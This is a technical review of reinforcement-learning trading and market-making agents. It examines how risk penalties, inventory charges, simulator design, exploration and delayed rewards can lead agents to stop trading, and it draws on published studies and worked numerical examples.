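*Deep Policy Gradient Methods in Commodity Markets* tested four strengths of risk penalty on European natural gas futures, with trading costs of 2 bp. The agents could hold any position from −1 to +1. They maximised only the next reward, which makes the one-step formula a natural comparison, although the penalty used the variance of the last 60 returns rather than a forecast. These are averages over four agent designs, with ten runs of each:

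| Penalty weight | Annual return | Standard deviation | Sharpe ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30.7% | 59.1% | 0.53 |
| 0.01 | 31.4% | 38.3% | 0.82 |
| 0.1 | 20.2% | 26.2% | 0.72 |
| 0.2 | 16.8% | 24.3% | 0.68 |

A small penalty cut risk by a third without reducing the return, but larger ones reduced profit a lot. The thesis's conclusion that the agent "hardly participates in the market" above a weight of 0.1 seems too strong. At 0.2, the standard deviation of the agents' returns was still about a third of the 72% for buying and holding, far more than it would be for an agent that was nearly always in cash. The results fit positions that shrink without reaching zero, as the formula predicts for a quadratic penalty. For one of the four designs, the standard deviation even rose, from 19.0% to 22.9%, when the penalty doubled from 0.1 to 0.2.

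Monaco and colleagues trained agents to trade euros against dollars minute by minute, with positions of up to $100,000, and tested them on data from 2022. They tried a tail-risk reward and one that subtracts λ times the squared distance from the average reward. In both cases, greater risk aversion narrowed the distribution of rewards. They do not report the risk-averse agents' positions or turnover, and the distribution would narrow in much the same way whether the agents took smaller positions or spent more of the day without one.

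*Risk-Averse Policies for Natural Gas Futures Trading Using Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (Hêche, Barakat and colleagues, 2025) provides clearer evidence of agents that stop trading. The study used three methods, C51, IQN and QR-DQN, which estimate the whole distribution of future rewards instead of just its average. The risk-averse versions chose the action with the highest conditional value at risk (CVaR) at level α, with a lower α meaning more caution. Each episode lasted five trading days and started with no open position. The agent could trade up to three contracts a day and hold up to ten, long or short, and it paid no transaction costs.

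Hêche and colleagues called a state risky if the agent held at least seven contracts while volatility was high. The table gives the average percentage of risky states over four test periods of 90 days, followed by the average profit:

| CVaR level | C51 | IQN | QR-DQN |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (maximises the average) | 43% / 882 | 61% / 666 | 50% / 681 |
| 0.9 | 36% / 596 | 58% / 757 | 57% / 752 |
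| 0.7 | 32% / 777 | 45% / 684 | 67% / 873 |
| 0.5 | 22% / 398 | 32% / 357 | 67% / 688 |
| 0.3 | 35% / 242 | 13% / 266 | 60% / 934 |
| 0.1 | 14% / 143 | 21% / 209 | 64% / 671 |

For C51 and IQN, more caution generally meant fewer risky states and less profit, with exceptions at 0.3 for C51 and 0.1 for IQN. QR-DQN showed no such pattern, and all its risk-averse versions took more risk than the ordinary one. The comparison with the first row is imperfect for C51 and QR-DQN because their risk-averse versions used different network designs.

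The averages don't show that IQN made a profit of exactly zero in six of its twelve test periods at levels of 0.5 and below, and that C51 did so once at 0.1. Gas prices moved throughout these periods, so the agents almost certainly held no position. Trading was free, so costs cannot explain this, but a CVaR objective can because it has a kink at a position of zero even without costs.

The exception for IQN at 0.1 also fits this explanation. That agent made exactly zero in three periods, but in the fourth it was in risky states 86% of the time, more than any other version of IQN. Because CVaR changes in proportion to the position, the agent has little reason to choose anything between nothing and the maximum. The ordinary IQN agent made between 325 and 568 in each of the three periods when the cautious one did not trade. This does not show that the inaction was mistaken, because the cautious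 agent had a different objective. To find out whether it was, Hêche and colleagues would have needed to compare the cautious agent's CVaR with that of the best available policy.

### Scaling positions instead of penalising volatility

A designer can limit risk without making cash more attractive by scaling each position to the market's volatility. Zhang, Zohren and Roberts (2019), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Trading*, multiplied the agent's chosen position by a target volatility divided by the recent volatility. The reward was only the profit after costs. If the target is 1% and volatility rises to 2%, a choice of "long" buys half a unit.

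Scaling a position shrinks its expected gain and its cost together. In the example, half a unit has an expected gain of 2.5 bp and costs 1 bp, so trading still beats staying flat. With a variance penalty at λ = 5, the same rise in volatility would lift the expected gain an all-or-nothing agent needs to trade from 7 bp to 22 bp. Scaling keeps that threshold at 2 bp. It also gives the agent fractional positions, even if it can choose only long, short or flat.

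Volatility scaling adds a small cost to holding a position, which a flat agent avoids. If the volatility estimate rises from 1% to 1.25%, a full position shrinks from 1 unit to 0.8, and at 2 bp per unit traded the adjustment costs 0.4 bp, even though the agent's chosen action is the same.

Zhang and colleagues tested their agents on 50 futures contracts from 2011 to 2019. The agents kept trading even though they were trained with a cost of 20 bp and a discount factor of 0.3, both of which discourage trading. The deep Q-learning agent reached a Sharpe ratio of 1.29 across all contracts, against 0.44 for the best simple rule in the comparison. Zhang and colleagues did not train an agent without volatility scaling, so their results can't be used to measure how much the scaling contributed.

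In their gas study, Hêche and colleagues used a similar reward, which divided each day's price change by recent volatility. This greatly improved performance, but their ordinary reinforcement learning agents were still generally no more risk-averse than a forecasting model that ignored volatility. Unlike Zhang and colleagues, they scaled only the reward, so an agent holding ten contracts in a calm market could still hold ten in a turbulent one.

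## Why market makers learn to stop quoting

With a quadratic risk penalty and no other cost, a trader can always find a position small enough to be worth holding. Most market-making agents can't do this, because they post orders of a fixed size and other traders decide when those orders fill. Whether such an agent should quote at all depends on what an average fill is worth.

### The value of a fill

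When one of its orders fills, a market maker gains the distance between its price and the mid-price, which is half the spread if it quotes at the best prices. The mid-price then tends to move against it because some of the traders who accept its quotes know, or have guessed correctly, where the price is going. This is called adverse selection. If the agent's reward includes an inventory penalty, the position also reduces the reward at every step until the agent closes it.

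Suppose a fill earns 1 tick and the price then moves 0.8 ticks against the agent on average, so the fill is worth 0.2 ticks. With a penalty of νh² per step and ν = 0.05, holding the unit for five steps incurs a penalty of 0.25 ticks, which lowers the fill's value to −0.05. The fill would break even if the agent closed the position in four steps and would be worth having if it closed sooner.

This calculation values the unit at the mid-price when the agent sells it. If the agent closes the position through another quote that also earns 0.2 ticks, the two fills together are worth 0.4 − 0.25 = +0.15 ticks. If it sells immediately at the best bid, it loses half the spread, a further 1 tick, and ends at −1.05 ticks. The value of opening a position therefore depends on how the agent closes it, and an agent that closes positions badly may be better off not opening them.

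Order size also matters because the quadratic penalty grows faster than the gain. In the example, ten units would earn 2 ticks but incur a penalty of 25. The best size would be 0.4 units, worth +0.04 ticks, but an agent that has to trade whole units can't choose that size.

Cheridito and Weiss used the markout, which compares the price of a fill with the mid-price some time later (30 seconds in their case), to measure the first two parts of a fill's value together. The spread in their simulated market was usually one tick, so without adverse selection a fill at the best price would be worth about 0.5 ticks. They posted ten lots on each side at the best prices, and the average markout was 0.45 ticks when all other traders acted at random. It fell to 0.26 ticks when they added traders who respond to an imbalance between buy and sell orders, and to −0.06 ticks when they also added traders who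 follow longer-lasting imbalances. In this last market, orders one tick further from the mid-price still had an average markout of 0.59 ticks, but they filled less often.

*The Market Maker's Dilemma* (2025) reports a similar trade-off in a live trading experiment with a Bitcoin futures contract on Binance. The orders most likely to fill tended to have the worst returns afterwards, so a market maker can't count on making more money by quoting where fills are easiest to get. Several commonly cited strategies were highly unprofitable in the experiment.

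### How rewards charge for inventory

An agent that receives its plain profit as a reward can earn more by betting on price trends than by collecting the spread. Spooner and colleagues found that this reward often made learning unstable and gave poor results on new data. They tried reducing the part of the reward that comes from inventory. Their asymmetric version, now known as the Spooner reward, reduces only the gains:

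R = S + G − η max(0, G)

S is the gain on new fills relative to the mid-price, G is the inventory multiplied by the change in the mid-price, and η is between 0 and 1. If η is 0.6, the agent receives 40% of any gain on its inventory but bears 100% of any loss. *Market Making with Deep Reinforcement Learning from Limit Order Books* (2023) combines this treatment of losses with a separate penalty on large inventories.

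The Spooner reward penalizes inventory even when the price is equally likely to rise or fall. With η = 0.1 and a move of one tick per step, one unit earns either +0.9 or −1, an average of −0.05, which matches the quadratic penalty in the example. At two units, the Spooner penalty doubles to 0.1 ticks per step and the quadratic penalty quadruples to 0.2. The Spooner penalty also rises when the price moves more, whereas the quadratic penalty stays the same.

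The Spooner charge is proportional to the size of the position, so it has a kink at zero, like a penalty on the standard deviation. If the charge over five steps is 0.25 ticks per unit and each unit earns 0.2 ticks, an order of any size, however small, loses money.

A penalty that grows with the size of the inventory is smallest when the inventory is zero. Lejmi (2026), in *Cooperative Multi-Agent Market Making on Prediction-Market Order Books*, argues that a term meant to control risk can therefore reward inaction. This is clearest for an agent with no position, because a fill on either side increases the penalty. Once the agent holds a position, the penalty encourages trades that reduce it. In the quadratic example, an agent that is one unit long adds 0.75 ticks in charges over five steps if it buys another unit, and saves 0.25 if it sells the one it has. An agent that follows the penalty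 too closely therefore closes its position and doesn't open another.

A strong enough penalty can also make an agent stop trading by widening its spread. In *Reinforcement Learning for Market Making in a Multi-agent Dealer Market*, Ganesh, Vadori and colleagues (2019) trained agents in a simulated market where customers trade with whichever market maker offers the best price. They tested three penalties on inventory gains and losses, including one that, like the Spooner reward, weighed losses more heavily than gains. When a penalty was very large, the agent set its spread so high that it stopped trading. They chose the penalty strengths for their experiments by trial and error so that the agent would keep trading. If other designers do the same, published results understate how often penalties stop agents from trading.

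### Agents trained on Amazon's order book

Mohl and colleagues observed this kind of withdrawal on real order data. Their simulator, JaxMARL-HFT, replays orders for Amazon shares from 2024 and inserts the agents' orders among them. Each episode lasts 64 steps, with 100 recorded messages per step. A second agent, which learns at the same time, must buy or sell 600 shares before the episode ends.

The market maker posts orders for ten shares and chooses among eight actions. It can decline to trade, quote two or four ticks away from the best prices, or quote one tick inside the spread. The other four actions favour one side of the book. Two of these place one order a tick inside the spread and the other order five ticks away from the best price.

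Mohl and colleagues compared the Spooner reward with a simpler one, BuySell, which rewards only the distance between the fill price and the average mid-price during the step. In the earlier example, BuySell would give the agent the full 1 tick for the fill and leave out most of the 0.8 ticks the agent loses afterwards. They also tested adding a quadratic inventory penalty. Both the Spooner reward and the penalty improved the value of the agent's portfolio, but no version made a profit, and the average loss was about 0.2 ticks.

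The trained agent used only three of its eight actions. Most often it chose not to trade. Otherwise it chose one of the two quotes that put an order inside the spread on one side and an order deep in the book on the other. The deep order would seldom fill, so the agent was in effect offering to trade in only one direction at a time.

The inventory penalty made the agent decline to trade even more often, which may be why the penalty improved the results. If the average fill loses money, fewer fills mean smaller losses, even if the agent is no better at choosing its trades. The agent's advantage over the Avellaneda–Stoikov model, a standard formula for setting quotes, is hard to interpret for the same reason, because an agent can beat a formula that keeps quoting in a losing market just by trading less.

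How often the agent declined to trade is uncertain. Lejmi cites Mohl and colleagues for a no-trade share of 61.1% to 97.7% "across three seeds", but Mohl and colleagues give no percentages in their text and don't mention comparing seeds. They describe the action figure as a distribution over three actions and add that the inventory penalty makes not trading more common. The two percentages may therefore come from agents with different rewards, in which case the gap between them would reflect the penalty more than random variation between training runs.

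### Was the inaction a failure?

An agent that never traded would have finished at zero, ahead of every market-making strategy that Mohl and colleagues trained, so by that measure their agents still traded too much. Agents that had to submit orders at every step did much worse, which also suggests that trading less was better. But they also chose from a different set of quotes, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of having to trade.

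But an agent learns only a small part of the strategies available to it, so its losses can be misleading. Cheridito and Weiss trained two versions of their agent that saw the same information and differed mainly in the probability distribution they used to divide orders among prices. In the market with all three types of trader and a limit of 20 lots, one version lost 6.18 ticks per lot over ten minutes and the other earned 4.99. Someone who trained only the first might have concluded that it was best not to trade.

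A market maker can also learn to stop quoting because it observes too little. According to Lejmi, the market maker in JaxMARL-HFT sees only the spread and its own inventory. It can't tell whether buyers or sellers dominate the order book, so it has to judge a quote by its average result over good and bad moments. If a fill is worth +0.3 ticks half the time and −0.7 the other half, the average is −0.2. The agent would then be right to abstain, although one that could tell the two situations apart would make money by quoting only in the good one.

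The agent may thus have been justified in not quoting, even if its designers could have made quoting profitable. On prediction-market data, Lejmi's redesigned market maker, which observes much more of the order book, quoted more often and lost less than a retrained version of the original, but it still made no profit on average. Better information may reduce the losses without eliminating them. Neither study computed the best available policy, so the original agent may have missed profitable trades.

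### Penalised agents that kept trading

An inventory penalty doesn't necessarily stop a market maker from quoting. In their 2026 study, Cheridito and Weiss trained agents with and without a penalty of 0.01 ticks per lot per step. The agents could place orders at several price levels every 30 seconds for ten minutes, and had to close any remaining position at the end. The table gives the average profit per lot in ticks, excluding the penalty itself, followed by the standard deviation:

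| Other traders | Maximum lots | Without penalty | With penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 2 | 7.95 ± 8.20 | 6.03 ± 2.81 |
| Random | 20 | 5.35 ± 2.39 | 4.66 ± 1.41 |
| Random and tactical | 2 | 9.55 ± 3.05 | 9.11 ± 2.20 |
| Random and tactical | 20 | 5.72 ± 1.28 | 5.68 ± 1.03 |
| Random, tactical and strategic | 2 | 9.05 ± 3.55 | 8.55 ± 2.40 |
| Random, tactical and strategic | 20 | 5.16 ± 1.35 | 4.99 ± 1.07 |

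Tactical traders respond to the current imbalance between buy and sell orders, and strategic traders to a smoothed version of it. The penalty reduced the standard deviation in all six settings, most in the first. The penalised agents left a negligible share of their lots unused. As adverse selection increased, they placed more of their orders further from the mid-price. With up to 20 lots, 60% of their order volume filled in the random market, compared with 44% in the market with all three types of trader.

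The penalty was mild, however. A lot held for all 20 steps would incur a penalty of 0.2 ticks, less than half of what a fill at the best price would earn without adverse selection. Cheridito and Weiss also set up the network so that leaving lots unused was less likely at the start of training than any other action, to reduce the risk that the agent would learn never to trade. They did not report what happens without this precaution, so the agents may have traded partly because of how training began.

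Nand and Guney (2026), in *Towards Robust Reinforcement Learning Market Making*, trained two agents in a simulated stock market and found that the one without a penalty stopped trading. That agent maximised profit alone, while the other was also penalised when its inventory rose above a set limit or its cash fell below a set minimum. The first agent's profit stayed at zero for long stretches. The second earned much more and generally kept a tighter spread.

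The form of the penalty helps to explain why it didn't push the agent towards inaction. The penalty is zero while the agent stays within both limits, so the agent can take its first few fills and hold a small inventory without penalty. The fill in the earlier example would keep its full value of +0.2 ticks.

Nand and Guney suggest that the first agent may have learned that most trades were unprofitable and widened its spread to avoid them. If so, what it learned was probably wrong. The second agent made more money in the same market, so a better policy than inaction was available. In the simulation, the prices that other traders would accept also varied randomly around the previous stock price and did not predict its next move. A market maker that bought slightly below the current price and sold slightly above it should therefore have made money on average.

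Nand and Guney's result shows that agents can stop trading without any inventory penalty, but it doesn't show how often penalties prevent this. They report no repeated runs with different random seeds, and Zeng and colleagues' 50 agents behaved very differently from one another even though only the seed varied.

### Replayed orders and simulated fills

How a simulator produces fills largely determines whether quoting makes sense. In Wang and colleagues' simulator, the price moves independently of the random fills, so a fill doesn't help predict where the price will go next. This removes adverse selection, the main reason quoting loses money on a real exchange.

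In such a simulator, an agent that can quote at any distance should never withdraw completely. If the rate of fills is A·exp(−kδ) and each fill brings a fixed charge x, the expected profit is highest at a distance of

δ* = x + 1/k

Each fill then earns 1/k after the charge, or about 0.67 at Wang and colleagues' baseline value of k = 1.5. A higher charge makes the agent quote further away and trade less. A charge of 0.5 per fill cuts its expected profit by about half, but no finite charge makes it best to stop quoting.

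Penalties widened the quotes in Wang and colleagues' experiments. When they trained an always-quoting agent against fixed market conditions without a penalty, its average spread was 1.68 and its average return was 66.8. A penalty of 0.5 times the square of the final inventory raised the spread to 3.01 and cut the return to 42.8. If the agent had kept its quotes at half the average spread on each side, the wider spread would have reduced its fills by more than 60%. Doubling the penalty lowered the return further, to 30.0, although the average spread narrowed to 2.30. The agent quoted 100% of the time in every case, so its quoting time did not show how much less it was trading.

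In a replay, by contrast, the agent's order fills when a recorded order would have traded against it, and the price then largely follows its historical path. The traders who sent the recorded orders may have had information about the next price move. An agent that buys from them before the recorded price falls takes a loss that a real market maker might have taken.

Replays also distort results because, as Lejmi points out, the recorded traders don't respond to the agent. When it quotes a tick inside the spread, none of them improves their price to compete, so it may win trades that it would lose on a real exchange.

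The loss of queue position that Mohl and colleagues suspect has the opposite effect. Orders at the same price fill in order of arrival. An order at the back of the queue fills mainly when incoming orders use up everything ahead of it, often just before the price moves past that level. An agent that keeps losing its place will therefore get worse fills. However, their description of a simulation step exempts orders that the agent reposts at the same price. If the simulator works this way, the loss mainly affects quotes that change price.

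Cheridito and Weiss's simulator is between the two approaches. Its traders are artificial, but they respond to the state of the order book, so their trades can predict the next price move and produce adverse selection. How realistic the amount is depends on how well these traders imitate real ones. An agent that quotes profitably in the simulator has learned to deal with some informed trading, but it might still do better by not quoting on a real exchange.

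### The option not to quote and the duty to quote

Wang and colleagues tested whether market makers benefit from being able to abstain. They first trained an agent that always quoted. A second agent learned when to use the first agent's quotes and when to post nothing, and a third could also use just the bid or just the ask. The second and third agents hardly ever abstained, with a no-quote share that never exceeded 0.09%. One-sided quotes made up less than 4% of the total.

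Wang and colleagues conclude that occasional refusals to quote improve returns or Sharpe ratios, but their figures offer little support for this. The second agent's two largest improvements in return over the always-quoting agent were 53.1 to 56.7 and 30.0 to 33.0. It quoted 100.00% of the time in both cases, so the extra return can't have come from abstaining. The agents' average spreads also differed, which suggests they used different quotes.

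The agents also had little reason to abstain in the test market. Prices had no trend and volatility was constant, so there were few bad moments to quote, and the agents couldn't recognise them because they observed only the time and their inventory. *ARL-Based Multi-Action Market Making with Hawkes Processes and Variable Volatility* (2025) later tested market makers at different volatility levels, and describes flexible quoting as a way for them to avoid risk when conditions are unfavourable.

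Some exchanges require registered market makers to quote for a minimum share of the time, such as 90% on the London Stock Exchange and 50% on Deutsche Börse. If Lejmi's percentages are right, Mohl and colleagues' agents quoted on between 2.3% and 38.9% of steps. Counting steps as time, that would meet neither requirement. Deutsche Börse lifts its requirement in exceptional market conditions, which may be when a market maker most wants to withdraw.

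A quoting obligation rules out never quoting, so a market maker that stays registered has to choose the best policy that complies, which may lose a little money on its trades. The maximum spread the rule allows also matters, because an agent could satisfy a rule that measured only quoting time by posting quotes too wide to attract many trades.

Exchanges can also pay market makers to keep quoting. Lejmi notes that Polymarket, the prediction market in the thesis, doesn't require market makers to quote but recently put $1 million towards rebates for them. A rebate of 0.1 ticks per fill would raise the value of the fill in the first example from −0.05 to +0.05 ticks. If the reward leaves out such a rebate, the agent may learn to refuse trades that would make money on the exchange.

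## Why early training teaches an agent not to trade

At the start of training, an agent chooses its actions more or less at random, so it can only compare not trading with trading badly. It can therefore learn not to trade even in a market where a good trading policy would make money.

### What random trading costs

Suppose an agent picks short, flat or long with equal probability at every step, whatever it already holds. Of the nine equally likely pairs of old and new positions, three involve no change, four a change of one unit and two a change of two units. The average change is 8/9 of a unit, so at a cost of c per unit traded, the agent pays an average of 8c/9 per step. Its positions don't depend on the signal, so on average it earns nothing before costs.

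At c = 2 bp, the cost is 1.78 bp per step, or about 3,640 bp over a batch of 2,048 steps, the size Zeng and colleagues used. If returns have a standard deviation of 20 bp per step, random variation typically moves the total by about 740 bp, so the loss from costs is easy to detect. By chance, the agent will also hold the right position on about 680 of those steps. If the signal is worth 1 bp per step, they add about 680 bp, with a standard deviation of more than 500 bp. One batch is therefore much better evidence that trading is expensive than that the signal is worth following.

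The agent could avoid the cost by staying in any of the three positions, but flat has an advantage because it lies halfway between the other two. Moving between flat and a random position costs 2c/3 on average, compared with c for long or short. If the agent holds a position with probability p, split evenly between long and short, it pays an average of c(2p − p²) per step. This cost falls steadily as p drops from 2/3 to zero, so every reduction in trading improves the reward until the agent stops altogether. A risk penalty adds λp to the cost, which also falls as p drops.

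Karzanov, Gulcehre and colleagues (2025) found this problem in *Regret-Optimized Portfolio Enhancement through Deep Reinforcement Learning and Future Looking Rewards*, using a PPO agent that divides money among shares, government bonds and a mixture of the two. Charging the full 0.25% trading cost from the start weakened the signal from the main reward, particularly during exploration. As a result, the agent often performed poorly on new data or kept its allocation constant, which is its nearest equivalent to not trading.

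Starting from a random network doesn't lead to inaction if the reward leaves out costs. In *AllocFlow*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained agents to choose portfolios of cryptocurrency futures. The reward was the Sharpe ratio of the chosen portfolio, held fixed for the next 24 hours, before fees and after scaling every portfolio to the same total size. The agent that started from an untrained decision network lost 75% a year after fees. The reward didn't encourage it to trade less or take smaller positions. At a fee of 5 bp, trading about four times the account's value each day would be enough to lose that much.

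### Why one trade loses when a longer one would pay

This example reuses the earlier fading signal, with μ = 1 bp and ρ = 0.9, and has no discounting. An agent with no position that buys one unit earns μ and pays c straight away. Whether the purchase was worthwhile depends on the decisions that follow it (the continuation).

If the agent chooses its later positions at random, the next choice costs c on average when it is long and 2c/3 when it is flat. Buying therefore costs c immediately and an average of c/3 more at the next step, so the expected gain is μ − 4c/3. If the agent always returns to flat at the next step, it pays another c to sell, and the gain is μ − 2c. If it holds until the signal has faded, it earns about 10 bp before trading costs of 2c.

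| After buying, the agent | Gain from buying | Pays if c is below | Gain at c = 2 bp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chooses positions at random | μ − 4c/3 | 0.75 bp | −1.7 bp |
| Returns to flat at the next step | μ − 2c | 0.5 bp | −3 bp |
| Holds until the signal fades | μ/(1 − ρ) − 2c | about 5 bp | about +6 bp |

For any cost between 0.75 and 5 bp, trading is profitable, but buying loses money on average if the agent then acts at random, as an untrained agent is likely to, or goes flat, as an inactive one is likely to. At c = 2 bp, the agent has to hold for five steps to recover the 4 bp round-trip cost. A random agent that has just bought has a 1 in 81 chance of choosing long four more times in a row. If the agent normally goes flat and acts at random on only 5% of steps, as QuantJourney's agents did by the end of training, the chance is about 1 in 13 million.

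As the agent learns to stay out of the market, its remaining trades look even worse. The more often it goes flat, the sooner it sells whatever it buys, so the average loss from buying grows from 1.7 bp towards 3 bp. Zeng and colleagues found that in trained policies, too, a trade's value depends on what the agent does next. Most of the trades that looked worthwhile under the optimal policy lost their advantage once the learned policy resumed.

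Signals that vary in strength can help an agent learn to trade, because the expected return from a strong enough signal covers the cost of a round trip in one step. In Zeng and colleagues' main simulations, the trading cost was 1.5 times the average size of the expected return. If the agent acted at random afterwards, opening a long or short position would therefore be profitable on average when the expected return was more than twice its average size, which happens on about 11% of steps. An agent could learn to trade on those steps, then learn to hold its positions, and then start trading on weaker signals. This may help explain why 39 of their 50 agents did not become falsely inactive. Fewer steps are profitable if the agent first becomes more likely to close its positions. If it always closes them at the next step, the expected return has to be more than three times its average size, which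 happens on only 1.7% of steps.

### Why exact policy iteration escapes

Policy iteration is a classic method for finding the best policy when the rules of the market are fully known. It calculates the value of every action in every state, assuming that the current policy makes all later decisions. It then changes the policy to choose the highest-value action in each state and repeats the calculation.

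Starting from a policy that always goes flat, the first round of policy iteration doesn't change the policy to "buy", because buying is worth μ − 2c, or −3 bp in the example. But it does change "sell" to "hold" in every long state with a positive signal, however high the trading cost. The agent pays c whether it sells now or at the next step, so waiting one step gains μ at no extra cost. In the second round, buying is worth about 6 bp because the agent will now keep the position, so the policy changes to "buy".

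An agent that learns only from its own experience can't make the first of these corrections if it never holds a position. Bhandari and Russo (2019), in *Global Optimality Guarantees For Policy Gradient Methods*, show that policy-gradient methods follow a version of policy iteration in which each state counts in proportion to how often the agent visits it. For the choice between holding and selling, the gradient is

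(share of time spent in the state) × (value of holding − value of selling)

If the agent is always flat, it spends no time long, so it never learns to hold. It then has no reason to buy, since it would sell again immediately.

In an example from Bhandari and Russo, an agent starts at the left end of a row of states. Each period costs 1 at the left end, 2 in the middle states and nothing at the right end. With five states, moving steadily right costs 7 in total, while staying at the left end costs 7 every seven periods. Yet a policy that chooses "left" in every state is a local optimum, because one move to the right leads to a period that costs 2 instead of 1, and the policy then moves the agent back. Exact policy iteration would correct the states nearest the right end first and work back to the start, but an agent that stays at the left end never visits those states.

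Even an agent that sometimes holds positions can get stuck if it doesn't observe them. In another of Bhandari and Russo's examples, an agent moves between two states. Staying on the left costs 1 per period, staying on the right is free, and moving costs 2. The agent chooses "right" with the same probability θ in both states. Its long-run average cost per period is (1 − θ)(1 + 3θ), which is highest at θ = 1/3. Small improvements therefore lead to θ = 0 and a permanent cost of 1 per period if θ starts below 1/3, and to θ = 1 and a cost of zero if it starts above. Because the agent uses one probability for both states, it can't learn to stay on the right before it learns to move there. A trading agent that doesn't know its position has the same difficulty learning to hold before it learns to buy.

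Starting some episodes with an open position would let the agent learn to hold without having to buy first. Bhandari and Russo prove that any policy where the exact gradient is zero is a best policy, provided there are finitely many states, training can start in any of them, and the policy can choose freely in each. *Analysis of On-policy Policy Gradient Methods under the Distribution Mismatch* (2025) still assumes that training can start in every state that matters. Trading experiments often don't meet this condition. Hêche and colleagues started every episode without a position, and so did Zeng and colleagues in their tests on Bitcoin prices. According to *PC-PG* (2020), without enough coverage of the states, policy-gradient learning may be stuck at a poor policy from the start, even when the initial policy is random.

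Q-learning is less likely to fall into this trap because it values each action as if the agent will then act in the best way it has found so far, rather than follow its current policy. A few chance purchases may be enough for the agent to learn that holding is better than selling, and it can then raise its estimate of the value of buying. If returns are noisy, though, so few purchases may lead to wrong estimates.

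### When the default is to keep the position

The trap depends partly on what the agent does when it isn't exploring. Consider two agents that choose a random position on a fraction ε of steps. On all other steps, one goes flat and the other keeps its current position. If the second agent buys, it keeps the unit until its next random choice. Buying therefore gains it μ/(1 − ρ(1 − ε)) − 4c/3, while the first agent gains μ − 2c + 2εc/3. At c = 2 bp:

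| Share of random steps, ε | Gain from buying if the default is flat | Gain from buying if the default is to keep |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | −1.7 bp | −1.7 bp |
| 50% | −2.3 bp | −0.8 bp |
| 20% | −2.7 bp | +0.9 bp |
| 10% | −2.9 bp | +2.6 bp |
| 5% | −2.9 bp | +4.2 bp |

When every step is random, the default makes no difference. As exploration declines, buying looks worse to the agent that defaults to flat and better to the one that keeps its position by default. For the second agent, buying becomes profitable once fewer than about 31% of steps are random, so it can discover this without first learning to hold.

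Noisy returns make the advantage harder to detect. At ε = 10%, the agent holds a purchase for ten steps or more on average. If returns have a standard deviation of 20 bp per step, the return on a purchase has a standard deviation of at least 63 bp, and the agent would need thousands of purchases to distinguish an average gain of 2.6 bp from zero. Holding positions also prolongs bad trades, so an agent that buys when the signal is negative loses more than if it sold at the next step.

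### Bad luck that the agent never corrects

Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, described how any learner that repeats what has worked and avoids what hasn't becomes biased against risky and unfamiliar options. They called this the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's cat, which burns itself on a hot stove and then avoids cold ones too. If an option does better than its average at first, the learner tries it again and discovers the error, but if it does worse, the learner avoids it and the error remains.

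A few early losses can make a good trade look bad to an agent, which then rarely tries that trade again and so gets little experience that could change its estimate. Staying flat doesn't have this problem, because its reward is always zero.

*Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* (Denrell, 2024) shows that the bias remains even if the learner keeps using a disappointing option but less often. In one example, a learner observes two payoffs from an option whose true average is zero, then takes ten more if their average is positive and only one more if it is negative. If the first two average +1, the expected overall average after ten more is 1/6, but if they average −1, the expected overall average after one more is still −2/3. When payoffs have a standard deviation of 1, the learner's estimate is 0.141 too low on average and negative 58.7% of the time.

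The bias is proportional to the standard deviation. At the 20 bp per step used above, it would be about 2.8 bp, so a position that truly earned 1 bp per step would seem to lose about 1.8 bp on average. Denrell proves that the same bias affects learners that give more weight to recent payoffs, as Q-learning does with a fixed learning rate. Most learners that correctly allow for the size of their sample still end up too pessimistic, although their beliefs are right on average.

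More experience eventually removes the bias, but an agent that has learned to avoid trading gains that experience slowly. If 5% of its actions are random and a third of those are "long", it tries going long on one step in 60. It would then need 96,000 steps to collect the 1,600 trials that we calculated earlier are needed to distinguish an average of 1 bp from zero. It needs that many trials for each state in which the signal has a different meaning. Denrell and March note that learning more slowly reduces the bias but also makes the learner persist longer with options that really are poor.

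Trading offers an unusual way around the problem because, as Karzanov and colleagues point out, a designer can often work out what the agent would have earned from actions it didn't take. If the designer replays historical prices and assumes that the agent doesn't affect them, the simulator can calculate the next return for long, short and flat positions at every step. Standard Q-learning and PPO use only the reward for the chosen action, so the designer has to add this information. Even then, the next return alone wouldn't show whether a position is worth holding for longer.

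### Rewards paid only on sale

Some designers reward the agent only when it closes a position. *Reinforcement Learning based Trading Strategy*, a teaching example that uses deep Q-learning, gives no reward for buying and counts the profit or loss when the agent sells. *Deep Reinforcement Learning in Cryptocurrency Market Making* (2019) describes a reward given only at closing, alongside one that changes at every step with the value of the position. The closing reward is +1 for a large enough gain, −1 for a large enough loss, and the percentage profit or loss for anything in between.

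If the agent pays the trading cost when it buys, the cost comes long before the profit. Suppose a Q-learning agent buys on the usual signal, holds the unit for ten steps and sells. It earns 6.5 bp before costs and 2.5 bp after paying 2 bp each way. With a learning rate of 0.1 and all estimates starting at zero, its estimate for buying is now −0.2 bp, because buying brought an immediate cost and led to a state whose estimated value was still zero. Only the estimate for selling has risen. The agent therefore rates buying below staying flat, even though its first trade was profitable.

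In the simplest form of Q-learning, the profit moves back one step each time the agent repeats the trade. If each step of the trade is a different state, the estimate for buying doesn't reflect any of the profit until the eleventh trade. Counting gains at every step helps, but not immediately. After the first trade, the estimate for buying would still be −0.1 bp, but the estimates for holding would already be positive, so the next purchases could raise the estimate for buying. PPO usually passes rewards back faster. With a discount factor of 0.99 and the setting Zeng and colleagues used, a reward ten steps away still counts for about 54% of its size when PPO evaluates the original purchase.

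*Multi-Objective reward generalization* (2022) provides some evidence that late rewards hinder learning. It tested a reward that, when short positions were not allowed, was zero except when the agent closed a long position. On Bitcoin and India's Nifty 50 share index, agents trained on this reward alone levelled off at a much lower score than agents trained on several rewards at once. The paper attributes the poor results to the lack of feedback, but a low score doesn't necessarily mean the agents stopped trading.

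Nand and Guney also rewarded both of their market makers for realised gains, which arrive late. This delay may have helped to stop the unpenalised agent from trading, but it can't be the whole explanation because the penalised agent kept trading.

Rewarding an agent only when it sells can also teach it to hold a losing position indefinitely, because selling at a loss brings a negative reward and waiting brings none. If the episode ends without counting the open loss, never selling the position is the best policy under that reward, so the problem is the reward rather than the training. Including the gain or loss on any open position in the reward at the end of the episode fixes this.

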